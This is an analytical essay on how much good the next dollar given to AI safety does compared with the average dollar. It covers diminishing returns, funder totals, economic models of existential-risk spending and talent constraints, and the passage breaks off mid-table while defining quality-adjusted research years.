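# Whether every dollar given to AI safety does equal good, and how the next dollar differs from the average

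## Average value, marginal value and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or they act in ways their makers never intended. AI companies and governments pay for some of the work, and donors pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, describes some of its grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Some pay for technical research, such as Percy Liang's work at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of tests that show how well an AI model can hack. Others pay for policy work, such as studies at the think tank RAND of how to protect a trained model from theft. Grants also support training, including online courses by BlueDot Impact, which has taught more than 4,500 people. Donors also fund advocacy groups, which press legislators and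 the public for rules on AI.

It is hard to compare a hacking test with an online course, and many donors don't try. They assume that a dollar given to AI safety does about as much good as the average dollar already spent there. This assumption combines the claim that all AI safety organisations do equal good per dollar with the claim that the next dollar does as much good as the average one. Either claim can be false while the other is true. If every organisation were identical but had already carried out its best projects, all would do equal good per dollar, but the next dollar would do less good than the average. If some organisations did ten times as much good per dollar as others, but each could repeat its best work without limit, the next dollar at each would do as much good as that organisation's average dollar, and the choice of organisation would matter a great deal.

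### Total, average and marginal value

Take an organisation with a budget of $1M. Its first $400,000 yields 80 units of good, the next $400,000 yields 40, and the last $200,000 yields 5. (A unit can be anything that measures good consistently. Here it stays abstract.)

The $1M budget does 125 units of good in total. Its average value is that total divided by the budget, or 125 units per $1M. The marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, given everything already funded. The best clue to it is the effect of the latest $200,000, which did 5 units of good, or 25 units per $1M. A donor who multiplies a gift by the average therefore overstates its effect by a factor of five. If V(x) is the total good that a budget of x dollars does, the average value is V(x)/x and the marginal value is the slope of V at x.

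The yield in this example falls from 200 units per $1M to 100 and then to 25. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good than the one before. If the fall continues past $1M, the next dollar will yield less than 25 units per $1M.

Most of what an organisation can tell donors about its past is an average. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field. That figure covers everyone the programme has taken so far, but an extra donation would pay for an extra place, which might go to an applicant who just missed the cut this year. The 80% figure is weak evidence of whether that applicant would go on to work in AI safety.

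Returns do not always diminish from the first dollar. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, written by the staff of that new fund for small projects, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs. Half of that sum may buy nothing, and the dollar that completes it may be worth far more than the average. Once the pilot is running, additional dollars can bring the usual diminishing returns.

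### When the next dollar is worth the same everywhere

Organisations can differ widely in average value and still do equal good with the next dollar. Suppose two organisations, A and B, could use money as follows.

| Units of good from | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| the first $1M | 100 | 30 |
| the second $1M | 20 | 20 |
| a third $1M | 15 | 15 |
| Average per $1M after two | 60 | 25 |

A funder with $4M who always fills the best remaining gap funds A's first million, then B's first, then the second million at each. With $2M each, A has now done 120 units of good and B has done 50, so A's average is more than twice B's. But another million would yield 15 units at either, so the two organisations do equal good per dollar at the margin, though not on average. At both, the next dollar does less good than the average dollar. Together they average 42.5 units per $1M, nearly three times what the next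 million would yield.

A funder who keeps filling the best remaining gap ends up with the same marginal value at every organisation it funds. A first dollar to any organisation it doesn't fund would have done less good. This describes a whole field only if funders agree on how much good filling each gap would do, have time to look at every gap, and are free to fund any of them. It must also be possible to fill the gaps in small enough amounts.

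The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, runs something close to this procedure and publishes the results. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a 2025 round in which twelve evaluators entered a "marginal utility function" for each application, a curve of how much good they expected from each further dollar. Tallinn entered similar curves for how far to defer to each evaluator, and software combined both sets of curves into proposed grants. The fund then reran the calculation with a larger budget, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where another $5M or $15M would have gone.

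The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, received the largest recommendation on the published list, about $2.0M, but would have received only $20,000 of a further $5M. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received $548,000 in the round and would have received $220,000 of a further $5M, or $1.2M of a further $15M. The evaluators evidently thought that the AI Futures Project had most of the money it could use well and that METR did not. A donor who copied the proportions of the fund's main list would therefore have given the most to the AI Futures Project, even though, by the evaluators' own curves, it should have received little of the next $5M.

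These curves are judgements, though, and the evaluators disagreed about them. The fund divided its evaluators into groups, and the two that recommended the most spending had similar totals, $15.0M and $14.0M. But one recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older research and advocacy organisation, while the other recommended $1.56M. So the money filled the best remaining gap as each evaluator saw it, which doesn't mean that marginal values were actually equal.

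The condition fails more plainly between funders. Coefficient Giving advises outside donors as well as its main backer, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2025 it wrote that it could typically point outside donors to options that do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers rate highly, and some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for it. Policy groups also benefit from funders who suit their political setting. For example, a group working on European policy does better with European money. Many grantees want any single source to supply only a minority of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures.

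Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it published that range, and it offered the range as a judgement, without a calculation. Its own AI safety budget has also grown a great deal since then. But the reasons behind the range are specific enough to check case by case, and they suggest that donors look for work that the largest funder cannot or will not pay for.

The condition also fails when grantmakers (people or bodies that decide where pooled donations go) are short of time. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking names staff time as the main limit on its impact. If no grantmaker has had time to examine a funding gap, it stays open however much good filling it would do. This probably matters most for small projects, since many large institutions do not make grants of $25,000. But a lone donor may not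 find those projects either. The team behind the Transformative AI Fund has an interest in saying so, but it fairly points out that donors without good contacts tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs another dollar.

### Two routes to an estimate

A donor can estimate the value of the next dollar from the whole field down or from one organisation up.

To work from the field down, a donor divides the total good the field does in a year by the field's spending, which gives the average value. The donor then multiplies this by the field's ratio of marginal to average value, and adjusts the result if there is reason to think the chosen organisation's next dollar is better or worse than the typical one. If A and B are the whole field, the average is 170 units divided by $4M, or 42.5 units per $1M. The ratio is 15 to 42.5, about 0.35, so the next $1M is worth 15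 units.

The bottom-up estimate starts with one organisation and doesn't use the field's total. The donor asks what B would do with a third million, estimates the good it would do, and subtracts the counterfactual, which is the good that would have happened without the donation. The counterfactual includes what B would have done with any money that other funders withhold because of the donation, an effect called displacement. If the result is 15 units, the two estimates agree.

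Real estimates will seldom agree so closely, and the disagreement is useful. Suppose the field-down figure is 15 and B's plans seem to be worth 60. Either B is unusually neglected, in which case the donor should be able to explain why other funders haven't supported it, or its plans are too optimistic, or someone has misjudged the field's total. It is worth spending an afternoon checking each possibility before making a large gift.

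Multiplying an estimate of B's third million by 0.35 "for diminishing returns" counts the same decline twice, because the estimate already reflects the fact that B has carried out its better projects. This turns 15 units into about 5. A's next dollar also gives 15 units, even though A's average of 60 is 1.4 times the field's average, because earlier funders have already used up A's advantage. Applying that advantage to the next dollar would overstate its value at 21 units.

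### Who pays, and what their totals count

The route from the field down needs a figure for the field's spending, and the published totals measure different things.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. It committed $168M in 2024 and $351M in 2025, and it expects to pass $1B in 2026, having committed $352M in August alone. These totals cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). They exclude biosecurity, which has received commitments of more than $150M so far in 2026. Many of the commitments run for several years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68M over three years, and the research group Redwood Research is to receive more than $70M over two. Some of the work funded by the 2026 commitments will therefore happen in later years.

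Even for a single year, the total depends heavily on what counts as AI safety funding. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, roughly three to four times the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for its own three headings in 2024. Other donors, and grants outside those headings, would have to account for the difference.

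The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3M in its 2025 round. About $9.7M of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified the 89 recommended organisations by cause based on their websites, and found that about 86% of the money, or a little over $29M, was for AI and 7% was for biosecurity. Someone else might classify a few of the organisations differently, but the shares would hardly change. The fund expects to distribute $20M to $40M in 2026, including special rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

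For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the usual place for individuals and very small projects to apply for funding. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35M, or about $4M a year. It funded other long-term causes too, although AI came to dominate. In 2026 its managers decided to close it, so its donors now have to choose where to give instead. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains how the managers will spend what is left. About $2.8M will go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share evaluators, with an expected payout of $15M to $25M in its first round. About $0.9M will start the Transformative AI Fund, the successor for early-stage projects.

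AI companies pay for safety work mainly by employing people to do it, and they publish no comparable total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, whose figures run to 2023, estimates their spending from staff numbers. It multiplies the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, this gave about $32M a year, with a range of $19M to $54M. The estimate was probably too low even then, because the doubling was based on charities and large companies spend more on computing. It is certainly out of date now.

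In a more recent Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $600,000 each, the older estimate's full cost for an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, the total is $180M a year, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Staff of these companies also matter as donors. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

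Among governments, Britain's spending is the easiest to trace. Its science and technology ministry budgeted £66M for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned £60M a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the finance ministry added £120M, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a lump sum. Spread over the four planned years, it would raise the budget by half. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is far smaller. Congress gave it up to $10M for fiscal 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and a bill before the House in June would authorise $20M a year. The bill's sponsor called that figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100M, then withdrew it. Both bodies test AI models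 and work on technical standards, so their budgets cover more than the catastrophic risks that concern most donors in this field.

Adding these totals together counts some money twice. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so the contributor who compiled the overview subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's total. Public and private totals also overlap. The US National Science Foundation announced $20M for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5M. Lightcone Commons will create more double counting, since its first round draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and the remains of the Long-Term Future Fund.

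The spending total also has to cover the same work as the estimate of good done. An estimate that includes methods invented by company teams must include spending on those teams, while one that covers only charities' work should leave out company and government budgets. The average also depends on the year. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together put about $380M into AI safety in 2025, counting commitments and pledges in full. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than two and a half times that combined total in 2026, so an average based on the 2025 figures already describes a much smaller field.

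## How the value of a dollar changes as the field's spending grows

A donor who estimates the value of the next dollar from figures for the whole field needs to know the field's spending, the total good it does, and the ratio of marginal to average value. Researchers usually express the total good as a reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can observe that reduction, so the published figures come from models, and the results usually depend mostly on one or two inputs.

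### Estimates of the average

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that estimates how much good one more early-career researcher does. The student assumed a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, and that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of the remaining chance. The calculator's estimate of the field's total is about 15,000 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which are years of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance, though the calculator adjusts only for how much researchers produce at each stage of a career. A new graduate with 3.6 years left before AI takes over the work contributes 1.7 QARYs, and the student assumed that 30% of this would not have happened otherwise. With about 90 billion present and future people at stake, the calculator's estimate is that the career does as much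 good as giving $13.6M to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, if they save one life per $4,000.

These inputs multiply, so halving any of them halves the result. Professional-grade forecasters in a 2023 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI researcher in a larger survey said 5%. Switching between those two estimates changes the result thirteenfold. Counting only the eight billion people alive today divides the result by eleven. The 5% per doubling has the least evidence behind it. It comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and the student admits that nobody has measured it.

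Redoing the model's multiplication gives about half the published value for the career. Adding 1.7 QARYs to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying that by 5%, 0.75%, 30% and 90 billion gives about 1,650 lives saved, worth $6.6M at $4,000 each. The write-up also reports that lowering the effect from 5% to 3% per doubling would cut the yearly value from $5.1M to $1M, but a proportional cut would give about $3M. So either the write-up leaves out a step or it contains a mistake. The factor of two matters little compared with the uncertainty about the 5%, but donors should know about it.

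If we assume a QARY costs $300,000, $1 billion buys about 3,300 of them. With the same inputs, that would increase the stock of research by 22% and cut the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 9,000, before accounting for what others would have done.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) makes a far more pessimistic assumption. In his main case, money can remove at most half of a 1% extinction risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at $310 billion, which makes the total about $31 trillion. The first $1 billion in Jones's model then cuts the risk by about 1 in 9 million. The two models' figures differ by a factor of 1,000, although both models start from a risk of roughly 1%. Most of that gap comes from the shape of the curve relating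 spending to good in each model.

The average good done per dollar also depends on the starting risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes AI more capable, and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, much of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The shift roughly halves the underlying hazard in both cases, but it removes 24 percentage points of risk in the first and 11 in the second. Two donors who agree on what research achieves can therefore report very different averages if they assume different starting risks.

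### From the average to the next dollar

The most convenient curve for total good is

B = A·S^η

where B is the total good, S is spending, A sets the scale, and η (eta) is the elasticity of returns, the percentage rise in total good when spending rises by 1%. The slope of this curve is η·A·S^(η−1), which is the same as η·B/S. Since B/S is the average value, the marginal value is η times the average. If η is 0.3, the next dollar does 30% as much good as the average dollar. Donors who treat the two as equal are assuming, usually without knowing it, that η is 1.

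The other common curve is

B = k·ln(S)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant. Every doubling of spending now adds the same amount of good. The slope is k/S, so a field that spends five times as much has a marginal value one-fifth as high. The calculator's 5% per doubling is very nearly a curve of this kind.

The choice of curve matters more when the field grows faster. The table shows the value of the next dollar after growth as a share of its value before growth.

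| Spending grows | η = 0.7 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.3 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 81% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| 5 times | 62% | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| 10 times | 50% | 32% | 20% | 10% |

On a logarithmic curve, the total and average value depend on the units of S, because ln(S) is a different number in dollars than in millions of dollars. The formula B = k·ln(S/S0) avoids this problem by measuring spending relative to S0, a starting budget at which the field had done nothing yet. The ratio of marginal to average value is then 1/ln(S/S0), which keeps falling as spending grows, whereas on a power curve the ratio is constant. For a field that has grown 150-fold since its start, the ratio is 0.20, and for one that has grown 1,500-fold, it is 0.14.

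A donor who knows the total good done at two budgets can estimate η by dividing the logarithm of the factor by which good grew by the logarithm of the factor by which spending grew. Organisations A and B from the earlier example together do 130 units of good with their best $2M and 170 with $4M. That gives ln(170/130)/ln(2), or 0.39, close to the true ratio of 0.35 for their next million. This estimate is hard to make for AI safety because nobody has a series for good done comparable to the existing spending figures.

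To get the value of the next dollar from an old average, a donor has to adjust for growth in spending and convert from the average dollar to the marginal one. People often forget one of these steps. Suppose a donor has an average for 2025, when the two large funders put in about $380M, and wants the marginal value at a budget of $1 billion, which is 2.6 times as large. With η at 0.3, the next dollar in 2025 was worth only 30% of the average, and growth cuts its value to 51% of what it was, leaving 15% of the 2025 average. With η at 0.7, the result is 52%. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that more growth is likely now that Anthropic has listed its shares.

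This example treats S as one year's spending, which suits work that must be done again each year, such as lobbying on current bills or testing new models. Research accumulates, so for research S should be everything spent so far. If the field had spent $2 billion before 2026, another $1 billion would raise the total by half. On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar would then keep two-thirds of its value, compared with 38% using the annual figures. The choice between annual and cumulative spending may explain much of the apparent disagreement about how fast returns fall.

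### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt made the best-known case for the logarithmic curve in two essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considers a field with many separate problems and assumes that their difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers of problems at each level. He also assumes that harder problems are as valuable as easier ones, and that no single problem is worth vastly more than all the others.

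A field might have thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $10,000 each to solve, ten cost $100,000 each and ten cost $1M each. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first $100,000 solves ten problems, the next $1M solves ten more, and the next $10M solves the last ten. Each batch does the same good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

Cotton-Barratt also checks what happens if researchers know exactly which problems are easiest, and if they know nothing and work on every problem at once. With perfect knowledge, returns are also roughly logarithmic. With none, they fall a little more slowly. For example, in a simulated field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, raising investment from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the marginal value to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule. Researchers' actual knowledge lies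 between these extremes, so he expects the rule to hold approximately in most fields.

There is some evidence of logarithmic returns in other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources of science grow exponentially, which is the pattern such returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although other factors may have slowed approvals.

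A donor can also work out k from such a pattern. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research spending grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% rise in resources adds about 0.6 months. Doubling the resources would add about 14 months. He uses the curve to work out how much sooner a grant makes progress happen, since most research not done today will be done later. In AI safety, the delay could be fatal if a dangerous system is built before that later research is done.

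Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that returns may be higher than the rule predicts early in a field's life and lower late in it. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. A square root means that η is 0.5. AI safety is young, so 0.5 seems at least as good a guess as the logarithm, though counting eminent people is a crude way to measure progress. The assumption that no single problem dominates is also doubtful for AI safety. If one discovery would make advanced AI safe and nothing else would help much, returns don't follow a smooth curve, and a dollar buys a slightly better chance of making that discovery in time.

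### How much a whole society should spend

Jones asks a different question, namely how much of its income a society should devote to the risk. In his model a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts the future. At the best x, the last dollar costs as much in present satisfaction as it gains in survival, or u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V. If s is the share of income spent, this condition becomes

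s/(1 − s) = η_δ × δ(x) × v

Here η_δ is the percentage fall in the remaining risk when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10M, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η_δ is only 0.01, multiplying both by v would justify spending 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

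For the full calculation Jones needs a curve for the risk, and he chooses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−αNx)

In the main case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and money can remove at most half of it. Each year's worth of GDP spent removes half of the removable risk that is left. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk without spending is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people give modest weight to future generations.

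Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it, so even the first dollar cost more than it gained. In the model, each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, later dollars are worth even less. The model therefore excludes projects that pay off only after a large initial outlay.

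The optimal share is less informative to a donor than it looks. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main case buys survival worth about three dollars to the people paying. The best budget is huge because that return falls so slowly as spending grows, but the return itself is modest by the standards of philanthropy.

His elasticity, η_δ, measures the change in the risk that remains, while the elasticity of returns used here measures the change in the risk removed. At the main-case optimum, η_δ is 0.275 and the elasticity of returns is 0.55, so a donor who multiplied the average value of a dollar by η_δ would get half the correct marginal value.

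Jones's model also provides no evidence about how returns fall at present budgets. When spending is $1 billion in an economy of $31 trillion, his curve is practically a straight line, and the next dollar differs from the average by about 0.001%. The student's calculator uses a logarithmic curve instead, and neither Jones nor the student had data from which to choose a curve. If the calculator's 5% per doubling is extended to $31 trillion, at $300,000 per QARY, the money removes 48% of the risk, compared with 25% in Jones's main case. The two estimates for a year of GDP are roughly similar, but those for the next billion differ a thousandfold, because the logarithmic curve puts most of the good at the beginning and Jones's spreads it almost evenly.

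Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questioned Jones's elasticity of 0.01 and asked what the money would buy, since most proposals for reducing the risk also change how fast AI develops. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) also asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar, and worried about the effects of $100 billion a year arriving suddenly.

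*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares the model with US spending on asteroid deflection. If returns there are constant, about $3 billion cut the chance of mass death in America over ten years by 12 in a million, which implies the country valued each life at about $0.75M, a tenth of Jones's figure. Diminishing returns would raise that implied value, since the last dollars would have reduced the risk by less. Chevalier suspects that countries also wait for others to pay, because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. The same would hold for AI, which is a reason to expect governments to leave good work unfunded.

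*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches an even larger number. In its model, a society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI scientist Yann LeCun estimates. But the model compares a risky future with one in which success is certain, so it estimates the value of removing all of the risk, not how much of it a given budget would remove.

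### Small field or short of people

One argument that returns are falling slowly is that the field is still small. Growiec and Prettner note that the world spends close to 0% of its GDP on AI safety. With so little funding, the field may not have found its easy problems yet, let alone solved them. Some longtime participants guess that returns rose over the first $100M or the first 100 people, as researchers found colleagues, shared tools and learned which questions were worth asking. Earlier cost-effectiveness models of AI safety assumed logarithmic returns, but only for about the first $3 billion.

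Fixed costs can make the next dollar do more good than the average dollar, even where returns are already diminishing. Suppose an organisation with budget S must spend F on premises, management and equipment before any research happens, and the good it does is B = A·(S − F)^η. The ratio of marginal to average value is then η·S/(S − F). If η is 0.5, F is $2M and the budget is $3M, the ratio is 1.5, so the next dollar does 50% more good than the average one. At a budget of $4M the two are equal, and above that the next dollar does less. The next dollar does more good than the average as long as S is below F/(1 − η). This probably describes many young organisations, but the argument is weak for a field that has been paying its fixed costs for years.

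Money may be growing faster than the supply of people who can use it. A count in September 2025 found about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety roles, at 113 organisations. According to MATS, applications to its training programme grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing AI safety research grows 1.25-fold. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. If the workforce grew by a quarter in that time, its commitments per person rose by more than 60%. Some of that money can raise salaries, but higher salaries add research only if they attract or keep people who would otherwise have done less useful work.

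The MATS figures also suggest that the field has enough would-be researchers. It seems to be short of people who can supervise them, manage teams and start organisations. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, evidently agrees, since its *Project Tailwind*, launched by September 2026, is a public call for founders to take on problems that "no one owns".

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. They also rated whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was +0.78 for the risk that people use AI to seize power and −0.14 for the risk that AI itself seizes power.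 Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for that second risk, while the rest leaned clearly towards fewer. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more resources, placing it tenth of fourteen, well behind advocacy and policy.

The organisers also reported broad agreement that talent limits the field more than funding does. They based this on memos that attendees had written for the meeting, not on a survey question.

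Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the guest list leaned heavily towards one cluster of views, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Before polling attendees, the organisers had also given them a reading list with several memos urging more work on the risk of humans seizing power. One organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos, though he didn't have full data on this.

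Kulveit's other objection, which matters more for marginal value, is that respondents could interpret the survey's question about what should change "on the current margin" in two ways. Some may have assumed that the whole field would grow, and voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. So the −0.14 may only mean that respondents thought a different problem was more neglected. It doesn't show that another dollar for the problem with that score does little good.

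The talent claim deserves somewhat more weight than the scores, because people who run organisations know which jobs they can't fill. But the memos predate most of 2026's growth in grants, which has probably made the shortage worse, and a shortage of research managers has little bearing on an advocacy group that could hire immediately. Such differences between programmes can easily outweigh the field-wide trend.

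### When money can buy research directly

The talent argument depends on the assumption that research needs researchers in fixed proportion to its other inputs. AI agents make that assumption less accurate, because a team can now use money to automate work that once required hiring people.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes what Coefficient Giving's chief executive called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution, formerly Sequent, is a nonprofit that started in June 2026 to work on the theory of alignment, meaning how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The money will pay for tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their AI models, for specialised chips for small and medium experiments, and for salaries well above what nonprofits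 and universities offer. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, so a shortage of grantmakers' time did not hold this grant back.

Resolution argues that theory suits automation because a principled approach makes it easier to tell which directions are worth pursuing. A mathematical argument can be judged right or wrong, which is often not true of a higher score on an experimental measure. If machines can do much of the checking, each human expert can direct far more work. Where only an expert can judge the output, expert time still limits how much the team can do, however many tokens it buys.

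The terms of the grant suggest that Coefficient Giving still worries about hiring. Only $108M is firm, and the other $52M, about a third, depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution writes that all of its research bets could fail. Because the grant is only months old, it is evidence of how much money one organisation can take on, but not yet of what that money achieves.

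Suppose a field's output is L^0.8 × C^0.2, where L is the number of researchers and C is spending on computing. With no new hires, doubling C raises output by 15%. If better AI agents change the exponents to 0.5 each, the same doubling raises output by 41%. The exponents are invented, but the example shows how a field can be short of researchers and still have good uses for money.

Cheaper research does not automatically make a donation more valuable. If a unit of research has price p, a budget S buys S/p units. On the logarithmic curve B = k·ln(S/p), the slope is k/S at any price, so a tenfold fall in p raises the total good but leaves the value of the next dollar unchanged. On a power curve, the same fall doubles the value of the next dollar if η is 0.3 and multiplies it by five if η is 0.7. Donors who are excited about automation are therefore counting on a fairly high η, or on AI relieving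 the shortage of people.

In Gan's model, moving computing power into safety research halves the hazard, which shows how much could be at stake. Committing that computing power before anyone knows how well the safety methods will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

### A funding bar that fell as the budget grew

Global health offers a rare example of a large funder estimating its own marginal value. Coefficient Giving divides the estimated value of each global health grant by its cost and compares the result with a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it still makes a grant. A bar of 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets that bar if it adds a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. *Technical updates to our Global Health and Wellbeing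 cause*, which Coefficient Giving published in 2021 under its old name, explains that the organisation uses a single bar to keep marginal value equal across its programmes.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving cut its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x and raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175M to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell had already lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 times the value of giving cash to very poor people. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar because it expects much more money for global health in future years, and funding weaker opportunities now makes more sense than leaving them until they are the best ones left.

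These numbers don't give a reliable elasticity. Spending grew 5.7-fold and the value of the last grant halved, which would make η about 0.6 on a power curve. But the $1 billion covers only part of the global health budget, the organisation calls it a one-off surge, and the bar moved mainly because of forecasts. The bar was also around 1,000x in 2022–23, before the organisation doubled it, so it responds to both increases and decreases in expected funding.

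Coefficient Giving thinks that as spending grows, returns fall more slowly at GiveWell than in its other global health grants, partly because delivering vaccines or bednets is easier to scale up than research or advocacy. AI safety work is largely research and advocacy, so its returns probably fall faster than GiveWell's.

For AI safety as a whole, a donor could reasonably do the calculation with η at both 0.2 and 0.6. A value of 0.2 fits a field with logarithmic returns that has grown 150-fold, and 0.6 is slightly above the square-root rule for young fields. At a budget of $1 billion, these values make the next dollar worth between 9% and 41% of the 2025 average. If both lead to the same gift, the donor doesn't need to determine the shape of the curve.

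## What has been measured about differences between organisations and programmes

Estimates of the next dollar's value differ less than fivefold across reasonable guesses about how fast returns fall. Published estimates for individual programmes differ far more. In the most detailed set, the best programme produces about 6,000 times as much research per dollar as the worst. If even a small part of that gap is real, a donor gains more from choosing the right programme than from knowing how fast returns fall across the field.

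Very few people have tried to measure these differences, and each attempt uses its own unit. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety estimated how many years of research seven programmes produce. The research firm Arb estimated what one training camp spends per new researcher. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who evaluates charitable projects, judged whether past grants had met expectations. Two other evaluators counted minutes of video watched.

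### Counting years of research

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety published models it had built to help it choose among programmes for bringing people into AI safety research, some of which it ran itself. It measured the benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), a unit whose full definition has seven parts.

| Part | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2,000 hours of research | |
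| Role | research scientist | professor 10, engineer 0.1, doctoral student 0.1 |
| Ability | average machine learning researcher | |
| Relevance | work on adversarial robustness | work on trojans 10 |
| Productivity | the researcher's career peak | midway through a doctorate, about 0.5 |
| Timing | research done now | research done in a year, 0.8 |
| Staying | certain to stay in AI | the probability of staying |

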